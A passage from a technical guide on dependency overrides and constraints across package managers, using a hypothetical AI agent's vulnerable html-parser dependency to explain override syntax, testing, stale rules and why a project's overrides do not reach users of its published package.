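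npm also accepts longer chains, so a rule can apply to html-parser only under page-cleaner and only where page-cleaner is under web-tools. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* allows one parent per rule and treats `top>middle>leaf` as invalid. Bun ignores such a rule with a warning. Yarn's *Manifest (package.json)* describes the same limit as "one level of specificity".

Bun compares the version selector in an override with the range that each package declares, not the installed version. The rule `"semver@<7.5.2": "7.5.2"` therefore applies to a package that declares semver ^7.3.0, since that range includes versions below 7.5.2, but does not apply to one that declares ^7.5.2. pnpm's `audit --fix` command writes rules in this form.

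pnpm used to apply a narrower test. Socket's *@pnpm/hooks.read-package-hook*, a comparison of two releases of a pnpm component, shows the developers replacing a check for a sub-range with a check for an overlap. Under the old check, the semver rule would have missed a package that declared ^7.3.0, because that range also extends above 7.5.2. That package could easily have been the reason for writing the rule.

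npm adds a complication when two packages share one copy of a dependency. Suppose a rule changes http-lib only under web-tools, but model-client could use the same copy. npm used to let the last link it processed decide which set of rules applied to the shared copy, so the result could depend on the order of processing. AlonNavo and owlstronaut changed this so that the more specific set wins. If the overridden version also fits model-client's range, both packages can now get it. A comment in the code admits that the logic "isn't perfect". Strictly, npm should install a separate copy wherever the rules differ, but this could create many duplicates to prevent conflicts that might never happen. The change came out in npm 11.2.0, according to the discussion under owlstronaut's pull request (2025).

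Two more details of npm's syntax cause trouble. The first concerns packages that the project also requires directly. If triage-agent itself listed html-parser ^0.9.0 as a dependency, an override to 0.10.0 would stop the installation with an EOVERRIDE error. npm requires the two entries to be identical, or the override can refer to the direct dependency with a dollar sign:

```json
"dependencies": {
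  "html-parser": "^0.10.0"
},
"overrides": {
  "html-parser": "$html-parser"
}
```

The developers then have only one version to edit. npm looks up the text after the dollar sign in the project's own dependency list, so a scoped package such as @npm/foo must be written as `$@npm/foo`. The example in npm's documentation omits the scope.

The second is a side effect of putting a version on the parent. A developer might write `"web-tools@<1.8": { "html-parser": "0.10.0" }` to mean "change html-parser if web-tools is older than 1.8", but npm also treats the key as a rule for web-tools itself and keeps it below 1.8. An entry named `"."` inside the braces avoids this by setting the parent's version explicitly.

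### Exact versions, ranges and forks

The value on the right of a rule can be an exact version, a range or a minimum. The choice matters more than in an ordinary requirement, because the rule's range replaces the declared range along with its upper limit. Suppose the developers write a rule for http-lib under model-client. The registry's newest versions are 3.5.0 and 4.0.1, and the maintainers later add 3.5.1 and 5.0.0. A fresh resolution would give:

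| Rule's value | Version installed now | Version installed later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `3.5.0` | 3.5.0 | 3.5.0 |
| `^3.5.0` | 3.5.0 | 3.5.1 |
| `>=3.5.0` | 4.0.1 | 5.0.0 |

The last row shows a common mistake. The rule "at least 3.5.0" is meant to require a security fix, but it also moves model-client to http-lib 4. If the lockfile already contains 3.5.0, the mistake can go unnoticed until someone resolves the project again. For a rule that only needs to enforce a minimum fixed release, npm recommends a range such as ^1.0.0, which stops before the next major version.

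If no fixed version exists, or the fixed one won't work with the parent, a rule can substitute a different package. Usually this is a fork, a copy of the code that someone else maintains. In the html-parser case, the developers might copy 0.9.5, apply the security fix and publish the result under their own name:

```json
"overrides": {
  "web-tools": {
    "html-parser": "npm:@triage/html-parser@0.9.6"
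  }
}
```

web-tools still imports html-parser by its old name and gets the fork. The functions it calls haven't changed, so the fork is less likely to break it than the jump to 0.10.0. In exchange, the developers now have to maintain a parser, and a scanner that searches by package name may not connect later html-parser advisories with @triage/html-parser.

npm also accepts a local folder or a Git repository as the replacement. A Git address can name a branch, a tag or a commit. A branch changes whenever somebody adds to it, so a commit is the closest equivalent to an exact version.

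pnpm and uv can also remove a dependency altogether. In pnpm, the rule `"web-tools>html-parser": "-"` deletes the link. If triage-agent never parses HTML, this gets rid of the flaw without adding any new code, though web-tools will fail if it tries to load the parser anyway.

### Overrides and constraints in Python

uv has both overrides and constraints, and the html-parser flaw shows the difference between them. In Python notation, web-tools requires html-parser>=0.9.2,<0.10. The developers could try a constraint in pyproject.toml:

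```toml
[tool.uv]
constraint-dependencies = ["html-parser>=0.10.0,<0.11"]
```

or an override:

```toml
[tool.uv]
override-dependencies = ["html-parser>=0.10.0,<0.11"]
```

With a constraint, uv must choose a version that both the developers' rule and every package's requirements allow. With an override, uv can choose any version the rule allows, whatever the packages require. Here, only one package sets a requirement, from 0.9.2 up to 0.10. The rule allows none of those versions, so a constraint would leave uv with no version to install.

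The constraint therefore rules out web-tools 1.6.2. uv then tries older releases of web-tools that the project allows, and may find one that accepts html-parser 0.10.0 or doesn't need the parser. If it finds none, the resolution fails. The override keeps web-tools 1.6.2 and installs html-parser 0.10.0.

When uv fails to resolve dependencies, its error message can show a developer which requirement to override. This is possible because uv's resolver uses an algorithm called PubGrub, which tracks exactly which requirements caused a conflict, as *Dependency resolution methods* (2026) describes.

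Astral illustrates overrides with pydantic, a data-checking library that many agent frameworks use. In its example, a package declares pydantic>=1.0,<2.0 but also works with version 2. The suggested override, pydantic>=1.0,<3, raises the upper limit without forcing the newer version, so uv can still select version 1 if other choices in the resolution require it. An override meant as a security fix must also raise the lower limit, or uv may keep the flawed version already in the lockfile.

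A global override or constraint takes effect only if some package in the tree requires the package it names. uv also lets developers limit an override to the requirements of one parent:

```toml
[tool.uv]
override-dependencies = [
    { package = { name = "web-tools", version = "1.6.2" }, dependencies = ["html-parser>=0.10.0,<0.11"] },
]
```

The rule covers every release of web-tools unless the developers specify a version, in which case it stops applying when the project moves to another release. A scoped rule takes precedence over a global one, and if the parent doesn't require the package named in the rule, uv adds that package as a new dependency. Even with scoped rules, two parents can't end up with different versions of the same package.

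uv overrides also discard any conditions on the original requirement. A package may require html-parser only on Windows, for instance, by attaching a marker, a condition that Python package managers evaluate for each platform. uv replaces the requirement whether or not the condition is true, so an override without its own marker can install html-parser on Linux as well.

pip has constraints but no overrides. pip's *User Guide* describes a constraints file as a list that controls which version pip installs but never causes it to install anything. A developer uses one like this:

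```
python -m pip install -c constraints.txt triage-agent
```

If constraints.txt contains http-lib==3.4.2, pip installs the in-range fix from the first case. If it contains html-parser==0.10.0 and every allowed release of web-tools needs an older parser, pip fails with a ResolutionImpossible error. Since pip 26.2, constraints files don't affect the temporary environments in which pip builds packages from source. Those environments need a separate build-constraints file.

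Older versions of pip unintentionally allowed something close to an override. Up to version 20.2, pip used the first requirement it found for each package, so a line in the project's own requirements file could take precedence over a conflicting range deeper in the dependency tree. The new resolver in pip 20.3 ended this. Developers who want to keep pip's style of commands can use uv's pip-compatible interface, which reads overrides from a separate file. According to Astral, an override forces the chosen version even if the result would otherwise count as an invalid resolution.

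pnpm has a form between an override and a constraint, which it calls a convergence override. The key ends in a bare @:

```yaml
overrides:
  "http-lib@": 3.4.2
```

pnpm applies this rule only to packages whose declared range already includes 3.4.2. In the first triage-agent case, both packages would move to the fixed version, and a package added later that required http-lib ^4.0.0 would keep its own copy. The rule can't break a declared range, so it wouldn't have helped with html-parser. Unlike a constraint, it also doesn't cause the resolution to fail. pnpm leaves the incompatible packages alone, including any that still have a flawed version.

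### Maven, Cargo and Go

An agent may also call tools written in Java, Rust or Go. Not every major package manager supports overrides, although HeroDevs' *Package override kill switches* claims that they all do. Pip doesn't, and the closest feature in Cargo, Rust's package manager, still has to stay within declared version ranges.

| | Rule in the top-level project | Can it install a version outside a declared range? | Copies of one package |
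| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven (Java) | `<dependencyManagement>` in pom.xml | Yes | One |
| Cargo (Rust) | `[patch.crates-io]` in Cargo.toml, which substitutes a Git or local copy | No, the copy's version number has to fit the range | One for each incompatible series of versions |
| Go | `replace` in go.mod | Yes | One for each major version |

Go developers rarely need `replace` to install a security fix. Packages in Go declare minimum versions without upper limits, so a project can usually require the newer version directly. Developers use `replace` mainly for forks and for going back to an older release.

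### How the feature developed

Yarn 1 introduced the feature to JavaScript in 2017 under the name selective version resolutions. Before that, Yarn users who wanted a different version of a transitive dependency had to edit the lockfile by hand. Yarn's *Selective dependency resolutions* gives reasons for adding the feature, including security fixes that a direct dependency's maintainers haven't yet adopted, unmaintained parent packages, and new releases that break something. Yarn 1 warned users when a forced version was incompatible with the original range. It also accepted patterns such as `c/**/left-pad` to cover left-pad at any depth below c, whereas current Yarn allows only one level.

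Yarn still has a command, `yarn set resolution`, that makes the change only in the lockfile. According to Yarn, a change made this way is lost if someone deletes the lockfile, while a rule in package.json remains.

npm had no equivalent for several years, and its users turned to a separate package called npm-force-resolutions. They copied Yarn's `resolutions` field into package.json and added a script that ran before each installation:

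```json
"scripts": {
  "preinstall": "npx npm-force-resolutions"
}
```

The script rewrote package-lock.json with the chosen versions, and npm then installed from the altered file. The package's page, *NPM Force Resolutions*, advised users to update their direct dependencies and file an issue with the maintainers before using the workaround. The workaround also added a security risk, because it ran another third-party package at every installation, and the command above didn't specify which version of that package to run.

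npm's developers were discussing a built-in design by April 2020, and native overrides arrived in npm 8.3.0 at the end of 2021. The old workaround hasn't disappeared. code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, a French government directory of open-source software, lists 730,095 downloads of npm-force-resolutions in a single month of 2026, more than five years after its last release. One project can account for a great many of these, since build servers may download the package again for every build, but some projects evidently never moved to the native feature.

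The syntax is still changing. Bun previously accepted only top-level rules, and older versions can't read a lockfile that contains the newer nested or version-specific ones. pnpm's *package.json* page for version 8 puts overrides in package.json, under `pnpm.overrides`, while the current documentation uses pnpm-workspace.yaml. A developer who copies a rule from an older guide may therefore put it where the installed version of pnpm doesn't look.

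## Choosing, testing and maintaining an override

An override makes a package run with a dependency version that the package's maintainers never said it supports. A successful installation shows only that the package manager applied the override. The project's developers have to check whether the package works with that version and notice when the override is no longer needed. This extra work is a good reason to look for another remedy first.

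### The order of remedies

Take the html-parser flaw in triage-agent again. Version 0.10.0 fixes it, but web-tools 1.6.2 requires ~0.9.2. The developers have five remedies to try, roughly in this order:

| Remedy | What it means for triage-agent | What the developers take on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Refresh the lockfile | Run `npm update` for html-parser and web-tools | Nothing lasting |
| 2. Upgrade the parent | Move to web-tools 2, if that version accepts the fixed parser | Changes to their own code where web-tools 2 works differently |
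| 3. Override | Force html-parser 0.10.0 | An untested combination, and a rule to remove later |
| 4. Fork or backport | Apply the security fix to html-parser 0.9.5 | The upkeep of a parser |
| 5. Remove the parent | Replace web-tools or drop web access | Rewriting part of the agent |

The order reflects who is responsible for compatibility. After a lockfile refresh or a parent upgrade, every package runs with versions that its own maintainers accept, and the project has no new rule to maintain. Upgrading the parent, web-tools, may break triage-agent's code, but the developers chose web-tools, know where they call it and can read its changelog. An override changes the version of html-parser that web-tools calls, and the developers probably know nothing about how web-tools calls it.

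Refreshing the lockfile can fix a vulnerable dependency by updating its parent. Suppose web-tools 1.6.3 requires html-parser ^0.10.0. The project's range for web-tools, ^1.4.0, already allows 1.6.3, so `npm update web-tools` installs the new parent and the fixed parser together. CVE Lite CLI, a free OWASP-hosted scanner for JavaScript projects, checks for this case. According to Help Net Security's *CVE Lite CLI* (2026), for npm projects the scanner recommends `npm update` for the parent when the existing range can lead to a safe version, and otherwise flags the parent for an upgrade.

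Cankurt warns in *CVE Lite CLI*, a review of the scanner, that upgrading the flawed package directly rarely lasts, because the parent package pulls the old version back at the next installation. That happens when the fix is outside the version range the parent accepts, but npm does not need to restore the old version if the fix is within that range.

The order is only a default. If a flaw is serious and untrusted users can reach it, an override can be released the same day, while a major upgrade of the parent may take weeks. If nobody maintains the parent, removing it may be the only lasting remedy. If the flaw is unreachable, the developers may leave it unfixed. pnpm has an `audit.ignore` list for such cases, and recent versions of pnpm 12 report the ignored advisories separately, so that a scan with ignored findings doesn't look like a clean one.

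Some tools and guides go straight to an override, the third remedy. pnpm advises developers to try `pnpm update` before writing overrides, but its `pnpm audit --fix` command writes overrides by default unless the developer passes `--fix=update`, which changes the lockfile instead. AWS Labs' *Fix Audit Issues*, a contributor guide, prescribes an override for any flaw in a transitive dependency and doesn't mention upgrading the parent. A team that follows advice like this will accumulate overrides for flaws that an ordinary update would have fixed.

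pnpm 12 also makes one kind of backport easier. A registry can offer a repaired copy of a version that it already hosts, under the same version number. pnpm calls the copy a revision and records its number and hash in the lockfile, according to Kochan, in *pnpm 12.0*. The command `pnpm update --patches` picks up new revisions, and an override can ask for one by adding a suffix such as `+r1` to the version. With a revision, web-tools could keep html-parser 0.9.5, minus the flaw, and nobody would have to contradict its declared range. But someone has to prepare the repaired copy and host it, and a scanner that looks only at version numbers will presumably go on reporting 0.9.5 as vulnerable.

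### Fixes that need no override

Automated tools can often find a parent upgrade that a developer would struggle to find by hand. In GitHub's node-forge example, that meant finding a version of selfsigned that accepted the fixed node-forge, then a version of webpack-dev-server that accepted that selfsigned, and so on up to react-scripts.

Until 2022, Dependabot returned an "update-not-possible" error in such cases. GitHub then connected it to the code behind `npm audit`, which already searched for upgrades that would remove a flaw. Because npm's audit works on every flaw in a project at once and Dependabot handles one package at a time, GitHub wrote a script that gives npm only the advisories for the package being updated. The script also traces the path from the project's direct dependencies down to the flaw, so the developer can see why an unfamiliar package appears in the update.

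For the example project, Dependabot could now open a pull request titled "Bump node-forge and react-scripts". Merging it would clear six alerts on node-forge without an override. GitHub released the change in September 2022 and reports that these errors fell by 42 percent on JavaScript projects between the first and last quarters of that year. The two quarters had different advisories, so the change may not account for all of the fall.

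The figure doesn't show how many developers merged the updates, and some had good reason to hesitate. When only a major upgrade will remove a flaw, npm moves the package to its latest version, even if that skips several major versions. Dependabot had previously made the smallest update that would work. An override was still useful to a team that couldn't immediately adopt the breaking change to react-scripts. Tools also can't find a parent upgrade before the parent's maintainers publish one, and pdfplumber's users had none available on the evening of the first pdfminer.six fix.

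OWASP's scans of agent projects with CVE Lite CLI show a similar limit. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, which had 1,683 packages in its lockfile, the scan found 31 transitive vulnerabilities and none in direct dependencies, according to OWASP's *Case Studies*. The scanner could offer only one command, an upgrade of the parent package verdaccio. n8n, a workflow automation tool, also had 31 transitive findings, and the scan found just one direct fix.

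These counts come from the frameworks' own repositories, which include tools for building and testing them. The verdaccio package runs a private npm registry, so flaws in its dependencies are more likely to affect the SDK's developers than the people who install the SDK. A project that depends on the SDK resolves its own dependency tree and may have quite different findings.

### How a forced version breaks its parent

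A missing function is the easiest failure to recognise. Suppose html-parser 0.10.0 drops a function that web-tools calls only for pages with tables. The override installs cleanly, and triage-agent starts and reads most pages without trouble. The tool crashes only when someone sends the agent a link to a page with a table, such as a price list, which may not happen for a week.

A changed default may cause no error. Suppose html-parser 0.9.5 discarded HTML comments by default and 0.10.0 keeps them. web-tools would then pass the comments to the model along with the rest of the page. Unexpected text might make ordinary code fail, but a model accepts any text. Attackers can hide instructions in comments because people reading the page don't see them, so the security update would have made prompt injection easier.

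An override can also hide an incompatibility with a peer dependency, which is a package that another package expects the project to supply so that both use the same copy. A plug-in usually declares the program it extends as a peer dependency. In pnpm, overrides also apply to peer dependencies by default, and an override whose value is a version range replaces the range that the plug-in declared. pnpm then checks the installed version against the developer's range instead of the plug-in's, so it reports no conflict even if the plug-in doesn't work with that version. Writing the override for `html-parser:prod` instead of `html-parser` limits it to ordinary dependencies.

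Some packages, such as the JavaScript bundler esbuild, combine JavaScript code with a compiled program for each operating system and processor. esbuild lists these programs as separate optional packages, each pinned to esbuild's own version. If an override changes the version of only the main package or only a compiled program, the two no longer match. CVE Lite CLI has a rule for overrides that conflict with a parent's exact pin in this way, and Cankurt notes that such conflicts make resolution unpredictable. It's safer to change the version of the main package, which then determines the versions of its compiled programs.

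A forced version may also need a newer version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The command `pnpm audit engines` lists installed packages that don't support the current Node.js version or platform.

pnpm itself caused one well-documented breakage. Its built-in compatibility database adds dependencies that published packages appear to have omitted. One entry gave @typescript-eslint/types, part of a tool for checking TypeScript code, a dependency on typescript that resolved to the newest release. pnpm therefore placed TypeScript 7 under older versions of @typescript-eslint. ESLint, the program that runs the checks, failed with the message "Cannot read properties of undefined (reading 'Intrinsic')", as Kochan describes. pnpm 12 removed this entry and others like it.

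No user had written an override in that case, but one with the value `>=5` could have caused the same error. Either way, a rule from outside the package supplies a newer major version than the package's code was written for. The error message contains neither the word "TypeScript" nor a version number, so a developer who saw it would have had to trace the error to its cause.

Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I Depended on You and You Broke Me*, looked for npm packages whose builds had failed because a dependency changed. About 12 percent of the dependent packages had been affected by a breaking change in a non-major update, which by convention should be safe. An override usually selects a version outside the range the parent package declares, so the parent's maintainers haven't claimed that it works. The risk is presumably higher, although the study didn't measure overrides. However,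 many upper limits are only precautions. npm automatically writes a caret range, which excludes the next major version even though the package may work with it.

### Testing an override

The first check is whether the rule changed the right copies. `npm explain html-parser` lists every installed copy and the chain of dependencies that brought it in. In an example from HeroDevs, the command finds two copies of the body-parser package. The project requires version 1.20.3 directly, while an old version of the express web framework brings in 1.13.3 through another package. In triage-agent, the developers should see only 0.10.0. If 0.9.5 is still there, the rule missed a dependency path. The equivalent commands are `pnpm why html-parser` in pnpm and `uv tree --invert --package html-parser` in uv.

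In Python, `pip check` compares installed versions with the requirements that packages declare, so it reports a conflict between web-tools and html-parser even when the override works as intended. Developers should expect this conflict and look into any others.

Next, they should scan the new dependency tree, because the forced version or a new dependency it brought in may have its own advisory. It helps to check more than one database. Sonu Kapoor, who maintains CVE Lite CLI, told Help Net Security that advisory sources differ in coverage, timing, severity ratings and the quality of their data on fixed versions. For instance, the second pdfminer.six flaw was slow to reach Python's database.

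A vulnerability scan doesn't test whether web-tools still works, so the third step is to run the code that uses the parser. An agent's usual tests may not do this, because developers often replace web access with canned results to make tests fast and repeatable, and then html-parser never runs. A better test is to save some real pages, process them through web-tools with the old parser and with the new one, and compare the results. The saved pages should include tables, comments, broken HTML and the kind of input the advisory describes.

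The comparison should use the text that web-tools returns, not the agent's final reply. A model's wording varies from run to run, and the model can often produce a sensible answer from a damaged page, which would hide the damage. The developers can also run web-tools' test suite with html-parser 0.10.0. Published packages often omit their tests, so the developers may need to copy the source repository.

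The last step is to rebuild from scratch and repeat the earlier checks. `npm ci` deletes the installed packages and installs exactly what the lockfile lists. This removes old copies on the developer's machine that may have made the tests pass or kept the flaw in place. The rebuild should happen in the environment where the agent will run because, according to pnpm, packages that contain compiled code can fail to load when copied from one platform to another.

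Many Dockerfiles copy only package.json and the lockfile before installing dependencies, to save time on later builds. pnpm 11 and later read overrides from pnpm-workspace.yaml, so these Dockerfiles have to copy that file as well. pnpm's *Migrating from v10* lists this among the changes that developers must make by hand.

### How overrides stop working

An override that passes all these tests can still fail later when the rest of the project changes. In June 2026 Kapoor scanned four JavaScript projects and found broken overrides in three, as Thomas Claburn reported in The Register's *Sniff out stale AI override advice with this open source CLI*. Cal.com, a scheduling application, had 90 override entries, 11 of which had no effect.

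The tool's author chose the four projects, and the sample is very small, so it shows that broken overrides occur in real projects but not how common they are. An override that does nothing doesn't prove that the application is vulnerable, because the flawed package may no longer be in the dependency tree, or its parent may have moved to a fixed version. Still, about one in eight of these entries did nothing, and nobody can tell which of 90 entries matter just by reading them.

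CVE Lite CLI checks for eleven problems, which OWASP's *CVE Lite CLI* lists by number. They are grouped by cause below to make them easier to understand, with severity ratings from Cankurt's review.

| Cause | Rules | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule is in the wrong place, or its nested form has no effect | OA003, OA005 | High; low to critical |
| The target package has left the tree | OA001 | High |
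| The tree has overtaken the rule | OA004, OA009 | Low |
| The rule uses a moving tag | OA002, OA007 | Medium; low |
| A vulnerable copy is still on disk | OA008 | Critical |
| The rule conflicts with a parent's exact pin | OA006 | Medium or high |
| The project's code imports a package it doesn't declare | PD001, PD002 | High; medium |

**A rule in the wrong place** is the easiest of these to miss because it looks correct in review. It often happens when a team changes package managers. After moving from Yarn to npm, a team may leave its rules under `resolutions`, which npm doesn't read. A team moving from npm to pnpm may copy npm's nested form, although pnpm expects `web-tools>html-parser`.

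Upgrading pnpm can also make it ignore an override. pnpm 10 read settings from the `pnpm` field in package.json, but versions 11 and 12 do not. If triage-agent's html-parser rule stays in package.json after such an upgrade, web-tools' own range applies again the next time pnpm resolves the tree, and html-parser 0.9.5 comes back. pnpm provides a program that moves the settings into pnpm-workspace.yaml, but a developer has to run it. The AWS Labs guide still tells contributors to use the old location.

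An override can also be in the right file but the wrong folder. In a workspace, which is a repository that holds several projects, pnpm by default uses one lockfile for all of them. With this setup, pnpm ignores overrides set for an individual project and reports which ones.

Misspelling a setting name is less risky in pnpm 12 than in earlier versions, which silently ignored unknown settings. In those versions, a rule under `overides` would have had no effect. pnpm 12 reports the unknown setting in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` and suggests the closest real name. The command fails if the project specifies a pnpm version and the running version matches it. Otherwise, pnpm prints a warning and continues.

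An override with a **missing target** is mostly clutter. If web-tools switches to a different parser, the html-parser rule has nothing to act on. CVE Lite CLI rates this as high severity, which seems too high for a rule that changes nothing. The rule becomes dangerous if a new dependency later brings html-parser back and the forgotten override forces it to a years-old version.

pnpm now warns about such rules by default, in a line that names each override that matched nothing. It does so only when it resolves the whole tree, so an installation from an unchanged lockfile may produce no warning. The warning also leaves out rules that remove a dependency, since a successful removal leaves nothing to match.

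**An overtaken rule** sets a minimum version that the rest of the dependency tree now requires anyway. For example, if web-tools starts to require html-parser ^0.10.0, a rule for ">=0.10.0" becomes redundant. CVE Lite CLI's term for this is a "stale floor". Developers can usually delete the rule without any effect.

An exact version is riskier. Suppose the rule pins html-parser to 0.10.0, web-tools now accepts ^0.10.0, and html-parser's maintainers fix a second flaw in 0.10.3. An ordinary update would install the fix, but the rule keeps the project on the vulnerable 0.10.0. ReversingLabs also notes that an override's target can become vulnerable as new advisories appear. The override checks alone won't find this because they don't consult advisories. CVE Lite CLI's `--check-overrides` option runs them together with an ordinary vulnerability scan.

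pnpm's convergence overrides, which apply only where the declared range already allows the chosen version, have a check of their own. When every declared range would also accept a newer version, pnpm warns that the rule is stale and names the version to use instead, according to Kochan, in *pnpm 11.11-11.14*.

A moving tag is a label such as `latest` that maintainers attach to whichever release they choose. When a package manager freshly resolves an override to `latest`, it installs whichever release has the tag that day, which can be a new major version. Once the lockfile has recorded a version, the project stays on it, so the same override may hold a release from two years ago. CVE Lite CLI checks for outdated releases of this kind only if the developer asks for network access, because the check has to contact the registry. An exact version or a bounded range avoids both problems.

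**A vulnerable copy on disk** is the one override problem that CVE Lite CLI always rates as critical. Even when the override rule and the lockfile are correct, the old code can remain in the folder from which the agent loads packages. An incomplete reinstallation or a cached layer in a container image can leave it there. A clean rebuild removes these leftovers, but it doesn't remove flawed code that another package bundles inside its own download. An npm override doesn't change bundled code either, so the developers need a new release of the package that contains it.

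The last group in the table concerns the project's own code. A developer might import html-parser directly in triage-agent but forget to list it as a dependency. The import works because npm has placed web-tools' copy at the top level, and the only mention of html-parser in package.json is the override. If someone deletes the override while tidying up, triage-agent may get a different version, or the import may fail after web-tools drops the parser. The remedy is to declare html-parser as a direct dependency before changing the override.

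CVE Lite CLI covers only JavaScript and TypeScript, and one person has written most of it, as Cankurt notes. So developers of Python agents have to look for these problems themselves. Some of the problems can't occur in the same form, because a Python environment has only one copy of each package, but uv overrides can remain after they are no longer needed or block a later fix.

### Deciding when an override has expired

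Most of these failures start with a rule whose purpose nobody remembers. Developers can prevent this by recording the reason when they write the rule. The record needs the advisory, the person or team responsible, and the condition under which the rule should go. A review date is useful too, in case the condition is never met. YAML and TOML files allow comments, so pnpm and uv users can put the record next to the rule:

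```yaml
overrides:
  # Advisory: (GHSA and CVE numbers), html-parser before 0.10.0
  # Owner: agent tools team
  # Remove when: web-tools requires html-parser 0.10.0 or later
  # Review by: 1 March 2027
  "web-tools>html-parser": "^0.10.0"
```

package.json doesn't allow comments, so npm users need a separate file, preferably one that an automated check compares with the list of overrides. It's worth recording GitHub's advisory number as well as the CVE number. pnpm identifies advisories only by GitHub's number, because the registry data behind `pnpm audit` doesn't include CVE numbers.

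The removal condition should refer to the version range the parent declares, not the installed version. Suppose a new release of web-tools accepts html-parser >=0.9.2,<0.11. A fresh resolution will probably choose the fixed 0.10 series, but the range still allows the flawed 0.9.5, and another package in a Python project could force the resolver to choose it. Deleting the override is then reasonable only if a scan will catch the flaw when it comes back. If web-tools instead requires ^0.10.0, the flawed version can't return through that dependency.

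To test whether an override is still needed, the developers can first update web-tools, then delete the override on a separate branch, install again and look at the change in the lockfile. If html-parser stays at 0.10.0 or later and the scan is clean, they can merge the deletion. If html-parser falls back to 0.9.5, they still need the override.

Two small tools for pnpm help keep overrides up to date. pkgstats' *pnpm-override-prune* looks for overrides the project no longer needs and exits with an error code if it finds any, so a build server can use it to block a change until someone removes them. pkgstats' *pnpm-audit-promote* deletes the lockfile, the installed packages and every override, reinstalls the project, and then runs `pnpm audit --fix` to put back the overrides needed to address current advisories.

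Starting again is thorough, but it may change many unrelated versions at once. It could also lose rules unrelated to any advisory, such as one that substitutes a fork or avoids a buggy release, because an audit would not restore them. A team with 90 undocumented overrides might try this on a separate branch to see which ones the audit restores. Testing overrides one at a time is safer for a project with four documented ones.

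The routine checks belong in continuous integration, the automated system that builds and tests each change. For a pnpm project they might be:

```
pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
pnpm audit --audit-level high
cve-lite . --check-overrides
pnpm test
```

`pnpm audit` exits with an error if it finds an advisory at or above the chosen level, which stops the build. The project should pin the scanner's version for the same reason it pins its other packages. The `--check-maintenance` option reports direct dependencies that need a major upgrade to receive a fix, so developers can see which parent to upgrade if they want to remove an override.

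The checks should also run on a schedule, because an advisory can appear when nobody is changing the code. A weekly run will find overrides whose target version has become vulnerable, and it can list overrides that are past their review date. If the fixed version is too new for the team's release delay, the team will need to make a deliberate exception. If web-tools still requires ~0.9.2 on the review date, the developers can ask its maintainers whether a new release is coming. If they get no answer, they should start planning to replace web-tools, since its next vulnerability may have no fixed version for an override to install.

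## Parts of an agent that a project's overrides do not reach

A package manager applies only the overrides in the top-level project, the one whose folder the developer installs from. npm ignores the `overrides` field in every package it installs and in the project's own workspace packages. Bun reads overrides only from the root `package.json`, and pnpm reads them only from the root of the project. uv reads them only from the `pyproject.toml` at the workspace root, and Astral documents the same limit for constraints.

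Without this rule, any installed package could change the versions that every other package gets, and two packages could have conflicting overrides. But the rule also means that an override doesn't help people who install the agent from a registry, and doesn't affect parts of the agent that another program installs.

### Publishing an agent without its fix

Suppose triage-agent uses web-tools 1.6.2, and its developers have written the override that replaces html-parser 0.9.5 with the fixed 0.10.0. They publish the agent to npm as version 1.5.0, and a user runs `npm install --global triage-agent`. On the user's machine triage-agent is only a dependency, so npm ignores its override and applies web-tools' own range, ~0.9.2:

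```
In the developers' folder          On the user's machine

triage-agent 1.5.0                 triage-agent 1.5.0
└── web-tools 1.6.2                └── web-tools 1.6.2
    └── html-parser 0.10.0             └── html-parser 0.9.5
```

The developers' tests and scans pass because they run on the left-hand tree. The problem is harder to spot because the published package.json still contains the override. npm is stricter about `packageExtensions`, a newer field for adding dependencies that other packages' maintainers forgot to declare. It also works only in the top-level project, and npm will not publish a package containing it unless the package is private.

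Commands that run a tool without adding it to a project have the same effect. npx, npm's command for this, first looks for the tool in the current project. If it isn't there, npx downloads it to a cache folder and resolves its dependencies from scratch. uv's equivalent, uvx, runs each tool in its own disposable environment, according to Astral. A published Python package's metadata lists its requirements but has no field for uv's overrides, so the package's own overrides don't reach the user either.

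Developers can see what their users will get by packing the agent and installing the result in an empty folder:

```
npm pack
mkdir /tmp/user-test
mv triage-agent-1.5.0.tgz /tmp/user-test
cd /tmp/user-test
npm init -y
npm install ./triage-agent-1.5.0.tgz
npm ls html-parser
```

If the last command lists 0.9.5, the release has the flaw. A user who knows about it can create a small project with a rule of its own:

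```json
{
  "private": true,
  "dependencies": { "triage-agent": "1.5.0" },
  "overrides": { "html-parser": "0.10.0" }
}
```

After `npm install`, running `npx triage-agent` in that folder starts the repaired copy. Cloning the agent's repository and running `npm ci` there also works, because triage-agent is then the top-level project again. In Python, the user can pass a file of overrides to `uv tool install`, which accepts both overrides and constraints, as the source code in Docs.rs' *uv 0.11.12* shows. Few users will do any of this unprompted, so developers who can't ship a fix should at least put the rule in their release notes.

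### What travels with a release

The simplest fix to ship is a change to the agent's direct dependencies, because every user's package manager reads those. The developers could fork web-tools, widen its range for html-parser, and depend on the fork:

```json
"dependencies": {
  "web-tools": "npm:@triage/web-tools@1.6.3"
}
```

No override is needed, and the fix reaches everyone who installs the new release. The developers have to keep the fork up to date until the original web-tools accepts the fixed parser.

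Until recently, npm also had a lockfile, npm-shrinkwrap.json, that had the same format as package-lock.json but could be published with a package. npm recommended it for command-line tools and background services, which would have included many agents. npm strongly discouraged it for libraries because users would lose control over updates to transitive dependencies.

That drawback appeared in a GitHub (2022) discussion of overrides that had failed to replace vulnerable packages. The npm maintainer nlf traced the failures to Appium, a tool for testing mobile apps, whose release contained a shrinkwrap file. Overrides did not apply to shrinkwrapped or bundled dependencies, so a shrinkwrap file that could deliver fixes to users could also keep them on vulnerable versions.

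npm 12 ignores shrinkwrap files, both in the project's own folder and inside the packages it installs. NewReleases' *12.0.0* (2026), a copy of the release notes, dates the change to 8 July 2026. If triage-agent 1.5.0 contained a shrinkwrap file, a user with npm 11 would get html-parser 0.10.0 and a user with npm 12 would get 0.9.5 from the same release. owlstronaut (2026), in *feat!: drop npm-shrinkwrap.json support*, gives no reason for the removal. Developers who need to ship a locked dependency tree should use `bundleDependencies` instead, according to npm.

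This field copies the packages it lists into the published download. NewReleases' *github npm/cli libnpmpack-v10.0.0-pre.0.0* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 pre-release of npm's packing component, `npm pack` and `npm publish` now stop with an error if an override applies to a bundled package. The developer has to remove the package from one of the two lists. npm 12 includes version 10.0.0 of that component, so presumably triage-agent's developers couldn't override html-parser and then bundle the result.

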